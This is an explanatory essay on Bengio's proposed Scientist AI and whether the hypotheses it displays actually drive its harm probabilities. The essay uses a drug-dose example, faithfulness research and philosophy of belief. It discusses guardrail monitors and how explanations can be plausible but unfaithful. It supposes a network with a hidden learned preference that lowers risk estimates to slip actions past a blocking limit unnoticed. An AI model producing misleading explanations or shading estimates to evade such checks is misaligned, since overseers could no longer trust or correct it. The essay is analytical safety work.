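# Do an AI scientist's stated hypotheses drive its predictions?

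## What does a Scientist AI state, and what computes its probabilities?

Scientist AI is a proposed type of artificial intelligence that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio conceived the idea, and LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation he launched in Montreal in 2025, is developing it. If a user asked whether a drug would help a patient, or whether another AI's proposed command would damage a network, the system would return a probability. It could also return readable hypotheses about how the relevant part of the world works.

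Bengio wants such a system because of how companies train today's leading models. Those models first learn to imitate human text and then receive rewards for answers that people approve of. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that this training risks giving a model goals nobody asked for, with effects ranging from flattery to deception. LawZero proposes training a system only to explain and predict instead.

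One planned use of a Scientist AI is as a guardrail. Before an AI agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action causes harm, and surrounding software would block the action if the chance exceeded a limit. An estimate that was too low would let a harmful action through, so people need a way to check the estimates. Readable hypotheses seem like the natural way, since a person can read and dispute a hypothesis but can't do that with the millions of numbers inside a neural network. How much the hypotheses help depends on how the system gets from them to the probability. Bengio and his co-authors described that process in 2025 and gave a rather different description in 2026.

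### The 2025 design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides the system into two parts. The first, the world model, takes in observations and generates theories that would explain them. Each theory is a causal model, a graph whose nodes are statements and whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph breaks a large body of knowledge into small mechanisms, each linking one statement to its direct causes.

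The second part, called the inference machine, is a neural network that takes a question, its context and a candidate answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no memory between questions. "Prediction network" is a plainer name that also fits the 2026 version.

The statements may be in ordinary or formal language, and each is assigned a probability of being true. Ordinary language models assign probabilities to words, so the chance that such a model gives to the sentence "the drug is safe" depends partly on how often people write that sentence. A Scientist AI would instead estimate how likely the drug is to be safe, however people phrase the claim.

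In an earlier blog post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio aimed only for hypotheses that are "somewhat human-readable". Training would favour hypotheses that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. Where a whole theory was hard to translate, people might at least understand its concepts, even if the relations between them had no compact verbal form. The 2025 paper makes the stronger claim that the system would lean towards readable theories without much extra pressure, because short, sparse causal theories tend to look like human scientific explanations anyway.

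The authors keep the theories separate from the network because they expect describing the world to take much less information than answering questions about it. In their example, the rules of the board game Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can train on as many games as the rules can generate. Similarly, the equations of physics are short but infeasible to solve exactly for a large molecule. But someone who has read the rules of Go knows everything in the "theory" and still cannot tell from it why a strong program chooses one move over another.

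### From many theories to one probability

Bayesian statistics gives the prediction network a definite target. Several theories usually fit the same data, and the Bayesian approach keeps them all and assigns each a weight.

The weight a theory has before anyone looks at the data is its prior. In the Scientist AI, shorter theories get larger priors: each extra bit of description halves the prior, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that the data would have come out as they did if the theory were true. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the weights of all theories add up to one, gives the posterior over theories. With D for the data:

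P(theory | D) is proportional to P(theory) × P(D | theory)

To answer a question, each theory makes its own prediction, and the predictions enter an average according to those weights. Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive. With x for the question and its context, and y for the answer:

P(y | x, D) = sum over theories of P(theory | D) × P(y | x, theory)

An invented example shows how this works. A hospital asks whether doubling the dose of a drug will injure a certain patient. Suppose that only three theories could account for the records on the drug:

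- Theory A: the kidneys clear the drug quickly at any age.
- Theory B: the kidneys clear the drug, and do so more slowly as people get older.
- Theory C: the liver clears the drug, and the blood-pressure tablets that this patient takes block the liver from doing it.

Suppose B takes one more bit to write down than A, and C takes two more than A, so the priors of A, B and C are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Suppose also that the probability of the hospital's records is 0.025 under A, 0.030 under B and 0.040 under C. Multiplying 4, 2 and 1 by these probabilities gives 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Dividing each product by their total, 0.20, gives posterior weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

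| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of injury under the theory | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| All three | 1.0 | | 0.155 |

The leading theory alone gives a probability of 0.01. The average is 0.155, and more than three quarters of it comes from the theory with the least weight. If the hospital refuses any treatment with more than a 0.05 chance of injury, a system that settled on theory A would approve the dose, while one that averaged the theories would block it. This is the 2025 paper's main safety argument for the Bayesian approach. Ordinary training doesn't favor a spread of explanations over any single one that fits equally well, so a network can settle on one and be confidently wrong.

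A person can also use the table to check by hand how new evidence changes the result, and can object to the change. For example, if a new study rules out theory C, the other two weights rescale to 0.625 and 0.375, the probability of injury drops to about 0.044, and the dose now passes.

Bengio's blog post proposed a different rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of harm under that hypothesis and blocks the action if any single product exceeds the limit. Theory C yields 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12, so it would block the dose by itself. The average is the sum of these products, so at the same limit this rule blocks nothing that the average would allow, but when it does block an action, we can see which hypothesis was responsible.

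### Why a network takes the place of the sum

The sum takes a minute with three theories, but nobody can carry it out over all the theories the design allows. The design sets no limit on a theory's length, so there are infinitely many. Long theories have tiny priors, but finding the short ones that fit well is still a hard search.

Even a single theory is often hard to compute with. The 2025 paper gives the example of wet grass. If a theory states how often rain wets the grass, predicting wet grass from rain is easy. Inferring rain from wet grass is harder because it means weighing snow, sleet, a sprinkler somebody may have left on, and every combination of these, most of which are not in the question. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of unmentioned facts. Computing the likelihoods raises the same problem, because the theories and the data both cover only some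 aspects of the world, and the calculation has to account for the rest.

Bengio and colleagues therefore turn to amortised inference, which does most of the computation once, during training, so that each later question needs little. Put simply, each training step draws a theory from the world model with a probability equal to its posterior weight, simulates a case under that theory, turns the case into a question with a known answer, and adjusts the prediction network towards that answer. Training repeats this step a very large number of times.

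In the hospital example, a thousand simulated patients would include about 500 under theory A, with 5 injuries; 300 under theory B, with 30; and 200 under theory C, with 120. The total is 155 injuries. If the training questions omit which theory produced each patient, the network minimises its error by predicting a probability of 0.155. It therefore learns the correct average without averaging over the theories.

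The world model cannot list all theories either, so it needs a similar trick. The paper's main candidate is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce objects with frequencies proportional to a given score. For theories, the score would be the prior times the likelihood. The paper favors this family of methods over the older technique of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step through the possibilities and can be slow and inaccurate when good theories lie far apart. Nobody has shown that the preferred methods scale. The paper acknowledges that researchers have so far tried them only on theories confined to one domain and short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

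In amortised inference, the stated theories supply the examples used to train the network. The trained network then answers in a single pass, without accessing any of the theories. Any influence they have on the answer comes through the network's weights, which also reflect everything else in its training.

Two details of the 2025 plan add to that. The first is that the network could in principle learn from simulated examples alone, but the plan also allows training on real data, such as text for the network to complete. Information from real data can reach the weights without passing through any theory, so it may affect predictions without appearing in any stated hypothesis. We can call this information "unstated knowledge".

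The likelihoods may come from the prediction network itself, because computing them exactly is infeasible. A theory that the network handles badly will then appear to fit the data poorly and lose weight. The paper describes this as reasonable and even useful, and uses it to explain why the system would prefer chemistry to quantum physics for large molecules, although the physics is more exact. But it also means that the network, which is trained using the theories, helps determine how much weight they get.

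### The 2026 design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bayesian target but rearranges the parts around it. The prediction network is now called the Predictor, written Q, which estimates the probability of a statement y given a context x. The paper's mathematics still defines the target through causal models and gives shorter models higher prior probability. But the system would write down for a reader a few statements relevant to one question, perhaps with a sketch of how they depend on each other.

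A new treatment of the training data, called contextualisation, marks every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source made a particular utterance at a particular time. Most text is classed as a communication act by default. The paper's example is a claim in the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The record would hold only that the Society stated this in 2025. The claim itself becomes a latent statement, which is one whose truth nobody has observed and to which the system assigns a probability, in this case presumably a minute one.

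The hypotheses also use the factual form, so a user who asks for the probability that a theory is true should get an estimate about the world, not of how often people endorse the theory. The paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm. It also specifies that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, which would bring in patterns learned from text that was not contextualised this way.

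A question can then reach an answer by two routes. The direct answer, which the authors compare to the fast "system 1" thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is the probability that the network gives in one pass. The mediated answer, their "system 2", brings in another trained model, the Explainer, and goes as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements relevant to the question. It may add a structure, such as a chain or a graph, that fixes the order in which the statements depend on one another.
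2. The prediction network gives a probability for each statement, and the system draws truth values, true or false, according to those probabilities.
3. The prediction network estimates the probability of the answer, given the question and those truth values.
4. The system repeats this with further draws, and with further sets of statements if it needs them, and averages the results.

With z₁ to z_K for the statements and truth values in K such rounds, the mediated answer is roughly:

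Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × (Q(y | x, z₁) + … + Q(y | x, z_K))

In the hospital example, suppose the Explainer proposes the single statement "this patient's blood-pressure tablets block the clearance of the drug". The network assigns this statement a probability of 0.2, and it assigns injury a probability of 0.60 if the statement is true and about 0.044 if it is false. Over many draws, the average probability of injury approaches 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.044, which is again about 0.155.

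The argument for the detour is an analogy with mathematical proof. A network asked directly whether a conjecture follows from some axioms may give only an uncertain answer. Given a good sketch of a proof, it can check smaller steps and reach a firmer probability. The Explainer is also used in training, where the network assigns probabilities to the statements the Explainer proposes and so learns about matters that no record reports directly. When a question involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include among its proposed statements that the claim is true.

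When the system returns a number, it can also return the proposed statements, together called an explanation trace. This trace is the 2026 counterpart of the readable theory.

Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". The prediction network produces all the figures in the mediated hospital answer (0.2, 0.60 and 0.044), and each is a direct answer to a smaller question unless the system breaks that question down further. A trace that states a hypothesis therefore splits the network's judgement into smaller judgements, which a reader still cannot fully inspect.

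The design also does not require a trace for every answer. The paper deliberately uses the same symbol, Q(y | x), for direct and mediated answers, because its arguments about accuracy and safety concern the probability itself and apply to both. A reader who sees only the probability cannot tell whether any latent statement was used to produce it.

LawZero's less technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), makes the stronger claim that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure". This fairly describes the mediated answer, but not the direct answer, which the formal paper also permits. The overview calls the two parts the estimator and the generator, and describes the generator as drawing out parts of a causal world model that were previously "only implicit within the estimator". This roughly reverses the 2025 design, in which the theories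 come first and the network learns from examples that they generate. In the 2026 account, the network already holds much of the knowledge, and the generator puts fragments of it into words. Those fragments can be accurate and useful, but they are not guaranteed to include the part that mattered for a given prediction.

### What exists so far

In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers and no prototype. The 2025 paper and the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues set out the idea. The third paper tests existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, not a Scientist AI. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activations and asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The overview describes the work as under way, with evaluations of each component planned at increasing scales.

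The formal paper leaves empirical tests to future work, including checking the measures that go with contextualisation and testing whether the network gives factual statements their intended meaning. It also does not verify that a network trained this way would keep the abilities of an ordinary language model, which the paper describes as a requirement for any useful version.

According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, published in September 2026, Canada and Germany are providing 300 million Canadian dollars, part of which will secure computing infrastructure for large-scale research. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from 10 November, still describes a system that researchers are building.

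Some ingredients exist on a small scale. The 2025 paper cites networks that sample causal graphs roughly in proportion to their posterior weight, and a language model that researchers fine-tuned with a GFlowNet objective to sample chains of reasoning. It also sketches a short-term plan, with weaker safety assurances, in which developers fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses and use it as a guardrail. The 2026 paper allows for a similar experiment, starting from a pretrained language model, to gather evidence about the approach. For now, most evidence on how stated hypotheses relate to predictions has to come from language models, and it bears on a Scientist AI only indirectly.

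### Readable theories and unreadable answers

In their 2025 discussion of interpretability, the system's designers, Bengio and colleagues, concede part of the problem. They write that a user could question the system about its leading explanations, but that the intuitive answer to a particular question, which is often also the more precise one, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the system to a physicist who knows the laws that govern flowing water. When she pours a glass, she relies on quick approximations her brain makes, which she may be unable to put into words, rather than on the laws she could recite.

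They propose that a user who doubts part of an explanation could ask for more detail on that part, and then for more detail on the answer. This would help a good deal where the system's knowledge can be put into words, but each answer would add more statements whose probabilities come from the same network. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the network's hidden layers may contain deductions that are never put into words. It also argues that training would penalise a rationale that fails to support its conclusion. If this is right, training would narrow the gap between what the system states and what computes its probabilities.

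Suppose two systems each answer the hospital's question with 0.155 and display theories A, B and C with their weights. In the first system, the number depends on the theories. In the second, it comes entirely from a pattern the network learned from thousands of patient records, which none of the theories mentions, and the theories are just plausible text displayed with the number. The doctor sees the same display in both cases. If a study then rules out theory C, the first system's estimate falls to 0.044, but the second's may not change. Do an AI scientist's stated hypotheses drive its predictions, and how could someone who sees only the display find out?

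## What would it mean for a hypothesis to drive a prediction?

In the hospital example, a doctor would find the theory-driven system's display as convincing as the records-driven system's, so the two systems must differ in some other way.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued for distinguishing two qualities that earlier research on explaining language systems had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's simplest example is a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text about it. The training makes the text more like what a person might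 write, but it doesn't guarantee any connection with how the decision was made.

They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. She may then rely on the prediction, or dismiss it, because of factors that did not influence it.

Showing that people make better decisions when they see a system's explanations isn't enough to show that the explanations reflect how it reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case that illustrates this. A system highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to its answer, but it picks random nouns and verbs when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights had nothing to do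 with how the system reached any answer.

They also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. A doctor who approves of theories A, B and C is therefore judging their plausibility. They do not exempt systems that designers describe as interpretable by construction, because that description also needs testing. LawZero makes such a claim when it states that predictions must flow through an interpretable structure.

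A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), points out that people may explain something to teach, to check that somebody has understood, or to justify and persuade. The paper treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because a persuasive explanation can convince its audience even when the model was wrong.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happens in a large network, so on some inputs it will not match the network. A critic can nearly always find such an input, so every method would fail a yes-or-no test. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs, and whether that is enough for practical use. They left the measure for others to develop.

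In the hospital example, a network might return 0.17 where its stated theories give 0.155, which would suggest that something unstated had a small effect. If the network returned 0.60, the theories would be a poor explanation of its prediction. An exact match would not be enough to show that the theories drove the prediction, since the records-driven system also returns exactly 0.155.

### Two standards

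We can ask two things of a hypothesis that appears next to a prediction, and each needs a precise statement.

Under the **causal standard**, a hypothesis drives a prediction if its content helped produce the prediction. Changing the content would then change the prediction to match, unless another cause would have produced the original prediction anyway.

**The justificatory standard.** Together with the available evidence, the hypothesis gives a reader good reason to accept the prediction, whatever produced it.

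The theories and their weights support a prediction of 0.155 in both hospital systems, so both meet the justificatory standard. Only the theory-driven system also meets the causal standard. If a study then rules out theory C and the records-driven system still predicts 0.155, that system fails the justificatory standard too, because the two remaining theories don't support that number.

A hypothesis can also affect a prediction without supporting it. Suppose the word "liver" often appeared in the records of very sick patients, so any hypothesis containing the word raises the network's estimate of injury. The hypothesis "the liver clears this drug quickly in everyone" would then raise the estimate, even though it suggests a lower risk. The causal standard therefore requires the prediction to change in a way that matches the content of the hypothesis.

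### Believing something for a reason

Philosophers have argued for decades over a similar question about people. Someone can have a good reason for a belief but hold the belief because of something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* surveys attempts to define the link between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it.

Most of these attempts are causal. A belief rests on a reason if the reason caused the belief, or keeps it in place, in an appropriate way. The word "appropriate" rules out cases like this one from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her was a cause of the belief, but it isn't his evidence for it.

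Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, and identifies them by asking whether intervening on the reason would change the belief. John Turri requires that the way the reason causes the belief display one of the person's cognitive habits, such as a pattern of inference. Each repair excludes Sylvia, and would probably exclude the network that reacts to the word "liver", if a network can be said to have habits of inference.

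The main rival is the doxastic account, from the Greek word for belief. On this account, a person's belief rests on a reason if the person thinks it is a good reason to hold that belief. The reason need not have caused the belief. The best-known support for the account is a story that the philosopher Keith Lehrer published in 1971.

The evidence shows that a lawyer's client committed seven of eight gruesome murders, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer, who has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, reads in them that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, and he believes it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a long, complicated argument that he recognises as proof that the client is innocent of that murder. But he also wants very badly to believe that the killer of all eight victims is in custody. Only his faith in the cards can overcome that wish,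 so the cards cause his belief and the argument plays no part in causing it.

Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. If so, a reason can justify a belief that it does not cause. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, disagreed because it seemed wrong to him to call the belief knowledge, or even justified, if the lawyer settles on it solely because of the cards. Marshall Swain agreed with Lehrer about the case but tried to keep a causal account. He argued that the lawyer's belief rests on the argument because the argument would have caused the belief if the cards had not.

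The doxastic account has its own awkward cases. Suppose a cult leader tells a follower that the follower's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. The follower accepts this, as he accepts whatever the leader tells him. It would be odd to conclude that his belief about the price of bread now rests on his belief in God. Similarly, it would be odd to conclude that an AI's estimates rest on its stated theories just because developers trained it to end every answer with "this estimate follows from the theories above".

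What other people can do with the lawyer's argument matters more here than whether he has knowledge. A court can follow the argument and acquit the client without caring about the cards. But the argument gives the court no reason to trust the lawyer about his next client, because he will go back to the cards. If someone finds a flaw in the argument, the lawyer will still believe his client is innocent. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account that uses this kind of test. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. Ruling out theory C applies the same test to the hospital's two systems.

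### People who misreport their own reasons

Asking the lawyer about the cards, or asking an AI what its estimate rests on, may not settle the matter. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed through a series of small experiments that people can give confident, sensible accounts of their own judgments that turn out to be wrong.

In one of them, 52 passers-by at a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

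In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent, for which the related answer was "Tide". Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the related answers from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the pairs, yet they explained their answers in other ways, saying for instance that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

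Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the causes of their judgments, but infer a plausible cause and report that. In one study, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Of those who read the description, 86% thought it had increased the passage's emotional impact, but removing it made no detectable difference. Students who read the version without it predicted that it would have increased the impact, so readers' reports about themselves matched outsiders' guesses, and both were wrong. On this view, a report is accurate when the real cause happens to be plausible, and inaccurate reports sound much the same as accurate ones.

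The experiments have limits, several of which the paper lists. The researchers chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The word pairs may have been only one of several causes, so a student who named another cause may have been partly right. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

More recent work finds that people can do much better. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes described by nine features, then report how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. For the average person, reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For choices between films, the correlation was 0.57.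 People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all of them, which suggests they were not just inferring the weights from their behavior, as an observer would.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects to the usual reading of the stocking study on different grounds. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, and that sceptics wrongly test it on the psychological causes of that process. The stockings' position could influence a decision without being a step in anyone's deliberation.

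We can't infer from these experiments on people how often an AI would misreport its reasons. But they do show that sincerity and fluency aren't enough to establish that a report is accurate. Morris and colleagues could confirm that their participants' reports were accurate only by comparing them with the participants' choices.

### Three causal claims about a network

The lawyer's belief has one cause that matters, and the story tells us what it is. With a neural network, "the hypothesis helped to produce the prediction" could mean any of three things:

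- **Run-time influence:** the hypothesis affected this answer while the network was computing it.
- **Training influence:** the hypothesis shaped the network's weights during training.
- **Internal correspondence:** the network's internal steps correspond to the steps in the hypothesis.

The last claim uses "cause" in a looser sense. In this sense, the written hypothesis accurately describes what caused the prediction, but the text itself may have had no effect. Each claim can be true when the other two are false, as variations on the hospital example show.

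A theory can influence a prediction at run time without having affected training. Suppose a doctor types in a theory, published in a journal this morning, that a certain fruit juice slows the clearance of the drug. The network finished training last year, but the theory raises its estimate for a patient who drinks the juice from 0.155 to 0.30. The network need not have worked out anything about clearance. It may have learned only to raise its estimates whenever a question comes with a warning.

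To illustrate training influence, suppose engineers train the prediction network on simulated patients, as in the 2025 design, and then delete the world model. The network still returns 0.155 without it. The network may contain something like a table of patient types and injury rates, with nothing that corresponds to a kidney or a liver.

Philosophers discuss a similar case in people. Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia and have forgotten where they learned it. Some philosophers hold that the forgotten reason is still the basis of the belief. Others hold that the basis must be a cause that sustains the belief now. The distinction matters to the hospital because, if a study refutes theory C, crossing the theory off the display will not change the network's answers, and somebody will have to retrain it.

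As an example of internal correspondence, suppose a network learned only from real patient records, without any stated theory, and happened to form an internal quantity that tracks how fast the liver removes the drug. The quantity falls when the patient takes the blood-pressure tablets, and the estimate of injury then rises. A researcher later studies the network and writes down theory C to describe what she found. Theory C is a faithful explanation by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, even though it influenced neither the training nor any answer. Showing that a theory matches a network in this way would take experiments on the network's internals.

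Bengio's 2025 plan offers training influence. His 2026 plan makes run-time influence by latent statements possible, but only on mediated answers. Neither plan by itself establishes internal correspondence.

Redundant causes are a further complication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle one could hold it up. Similarly, a network might have theory C in its context and also a pattern in its weights that is sufficient for the same estimate. Removing the theory would then leave the estimate unchanged, but this wouldn't prove that the theory had contributed nothing. It would show that the estimate doesn't depend on the theory, so a doctor may not be able to correct the estimate by correcting the theory.

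### When the origin of a prediction matters

The justificatory standard is enough when people can check a result without knowing where it came from. A mathematician can verify a proof line by line even if a machine that nobody understands produced it. A hospital can test a predicted drug interaction in a trial without asking what led to the prediction.

Philosophers of science eventually came to a similar view about the origin of ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton expected a good method to produce new knowledge and validate it at the same time. In the 19th century it became more common to validate a hypothesis by testing its consequences, and many came to think that an idea's merit did not depend on how someone had arrived at it. William Whewell, a philosopher of that period, held that discovery starts with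 a "happy thought" that no rule can produce. Twentieth-century philosophers distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone conceives a hypothesis, from the context of justification, in which people assess the support for it. The terms are often associated with Hans Reichenbach.

In this tradition, theory C deserves a test even if it came out of an opaque network. But the distinction is about where hypotheses come from, and our question is where predictions come from. A successful prediction supports theory C only if it follows from theory C. If the network used unstated knowledge to produce a number that the theory does not imply, the number's accuracy does not support the theory. So even when a hypothesis's origin doesn't matter, somebody has to be able to derive the prediction from it.

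*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar use for the explanations that today's language models give of their own answers, treating them as arguments for people to weigh. A model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The paper also holds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible if the first applies only where the doctor can check the argument independently, for example by ordering a liver test. She needs to know what led the model to its answer only when she has to rely on the model's assessment of how the evidence adds up.

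People often can't check a harm estimate against what happens. Suppose an AI agent proposes a command for a power grid's control system, and a Scientist AI estimates the chance of a blackout at 0.001. If the surrounding software blocks the command, nobody learns whether it would have caused a blackout. If the command goes ahead and nothing happens, that is very weak evidence for the estimate. Even if the true risk were 0.01, ten times the estimate, 100 such commands would still have a 37% chance of causing no blackouts.

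An engineer who reviews the estimate has to rely mostly on the stated hypotheses. If she had independent evidence for every hypothesis and every weight, she could calculate the risk without the network, but she usually won't have that evidence. The weights come from the network, and she can't easily tell whether the list of hypotheses omits some way for the grid to fail. A system could also probably find a few true statements about the grid to support almost any low number, and the justificatory standard gives little protection against this kind of selection. She needs run-time influence, which means that the estimate depends on the hypotheses, so that when she corrects one of them, she also corrects the estimate.

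A search for hidden motives most clearly needs the causal standard, because a motive is a cause. Suppose training happened to reward estimates that let actions through, and the network now returns 0.04, just under the limit of 0.05, where its other knowledge would lead to 0.06. An auditor may find that the stated hypotheses support 0.04 quite well, but she still won't know whether the limit affected the estimate. Showing that the hypotheses influenced the estimate at run time would not settle it either, because they might have lowered it from 0.20 to 0.06 and the learned preference might have lowered it from there to 0.04. She needs evidence that nothing unstated changed the estimate by much, and to get it she would have to compare the hypotheses with the network's internal steps.

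### An objection from scientific practice

A scientist could reply that this division sets too low a standard for her own field. Scientists usually want a theory to help them judge which untested predictions to trust, and a theory that played no part in producing the predictions is a poor guide to where those predictions will fail.

Suppose the network predicts that the higher dose will injure people who take the blood-pressure tablets. It also displays theory C, that the tablets block the liver, which supports the prediction. A trial at one hospital confirms the prediction. But the network relied on a pattern it did not state. Doctors at that hospital prescribe the tablets mainly to people with weak hearts, and weak hearts make the dose dangerous. At another hospital, doctors prescribe the same tablets to people who are otherwise healthy, and the network's predictions there are badly wrong.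 Readers could not have foreseen this from theory C, because the tablets should block the liver equally well in both places.

By the definition in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the paper's experiments, one language model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then guessed the first model's answer about a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations removed 11% to 37% of the wrong guesses. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five of the guessing models to the wrong answer.

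In one such failure, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had used its stated principle to predict that choice would have been wrong.

These experiments measure how well an explanation predicts behaviour, and an explanation could predict it well without having caused any answer. Meeting the objection therefore requires internal correspondence, or at least enough agreement between the hypothesis and the network across the cases that matter. Run-time influence on a single answer would not be enough.

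The objection seems right about theories but wrong about single results. A proof that passes every check still holds, and so does a drug interaction that a good trial has confirmed in the population it studied. In other cases, much depends on how the scientist makes her predictions. If she calculates them from theory C herself, ordinary experiments will expose its mistakes. She would predict injuries among the healthy tablet-takers, find none and drop the theory. If she gets her predictions from the network and uses the theory to judge where they are reliable, she may keep trusting them where the network has no basis for them. A Scientist AI that returns probabilities with hypotheses beside them makes it very convenient to work the second way.

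## How can a prediction bypass the hypotheses stated beside it?

The hospital's records-driven system was obviously flawed because nothing in it connected the theories to the number. Both of Bengio's designs connect them, either in training or in the averaging that produces a mediated answer. But the connections are loose, and the designs as described in the two papers leave at least six ways for a prediction to bypass the hypotheses. Nobody has observed these in a Scientist AI, and training for consistency might make some of them less likely.

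### An answer first and an explanation later

The network can return 0.155 in one pass, and a separate request can then produce the theories. This is the normal order in the 2025 design. Bengio and colleagues explained there that a stated mechanism would settle the answer if the question listed every direct cause of the outcome, but people's questions hardly ever do. People ask whether a patient will be injured without mentioning her kidneys, diet or other prescriptions, so the network has to estimate what they left out.

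The 2026 design also allows direct answers, but requiring mediated ones would not guarantee that the hypotheses affect the predictions. When the network estimates the probability of an injury under a latent statement, it still receives the whole question, and its answer may depend on the question alone. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the patient was born on a Tuesday". The network gives this a probability of 1/7 and puts the risk of injury at 0.155 whether or not the statement is true. The mediated answer is then 1/7 × 0.155 + 6/7 × 0.155 = 0.155. The sum is correct, because the law of total probability holds for irrelevant statements too. A statement about the patient's liver could have just as little effect on the prediction, even though a doctor would find it far more convincing.

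Developers could expose a bypass by showing the prediction with the statement assumed true and then assumed false. The statement mattered to the answer if the two figures are far apart, such as 0.60 and 0.044, but not if both are 0.155. Developers could also withhold the question's details at the last step so that only the latent statements informed the answer, although unstated information can leak through such designs too.

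### Knowledge that no theory contains

The short-term plan of 2025 is the most vulnerable to the influence of unstated knowledge because it fine-tunes an existing frontier model. Such a model has already learned from an enormous amount of text without separating its knowledge into causes and effects, as the 2025 paper points out. Fine-tuning trains it to write explanations but doesn't remove what it learned before, and any of that could affect a prediction.

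The long-term plan trains the network from scratch but allows real data alongside the simulated cases. Suppose 1,000 simulated patients include 155 injuries, as the hospital's three theories imply, and developers add 1,000 real patients with 300 injuries. A network that couldn't tell the two groups apart would learn a risk of 455 in 2,000, or about 0.23, while the theories stated beside it would still imply 0.155. The network's prediction would reflect the extra injuries even if nobody had yet found a hypothesis that explains them.

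In 2026, Bengio and colleagues closed off part of this route by ruling out a pretrained language model as the starting point, except in experiments. The network would still learn directly from real records, most of which are the same kinds of text, labelled with who said what and when. They argue that the labelling loses no information. A network that learned such data well could, in principle, reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word predictions. Bengio and colleagues treat matching those predictions as an engineering requirement and have not tested it. If they met it, the network would contain roughly as much knowledge as a language model, and the Explainer would put very little of that knowledge into words for any one question.

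Training the network only on simulated cases would prevent its predictions from bypassing the hypotheses, at least in the sense that everything it learned would come from some theory. But it would then learn nothing that the theories had missed. Developers seem unlikely to accept that limitation if adding a few million real records improved the predictions.

### A hypothesis that works as a cue

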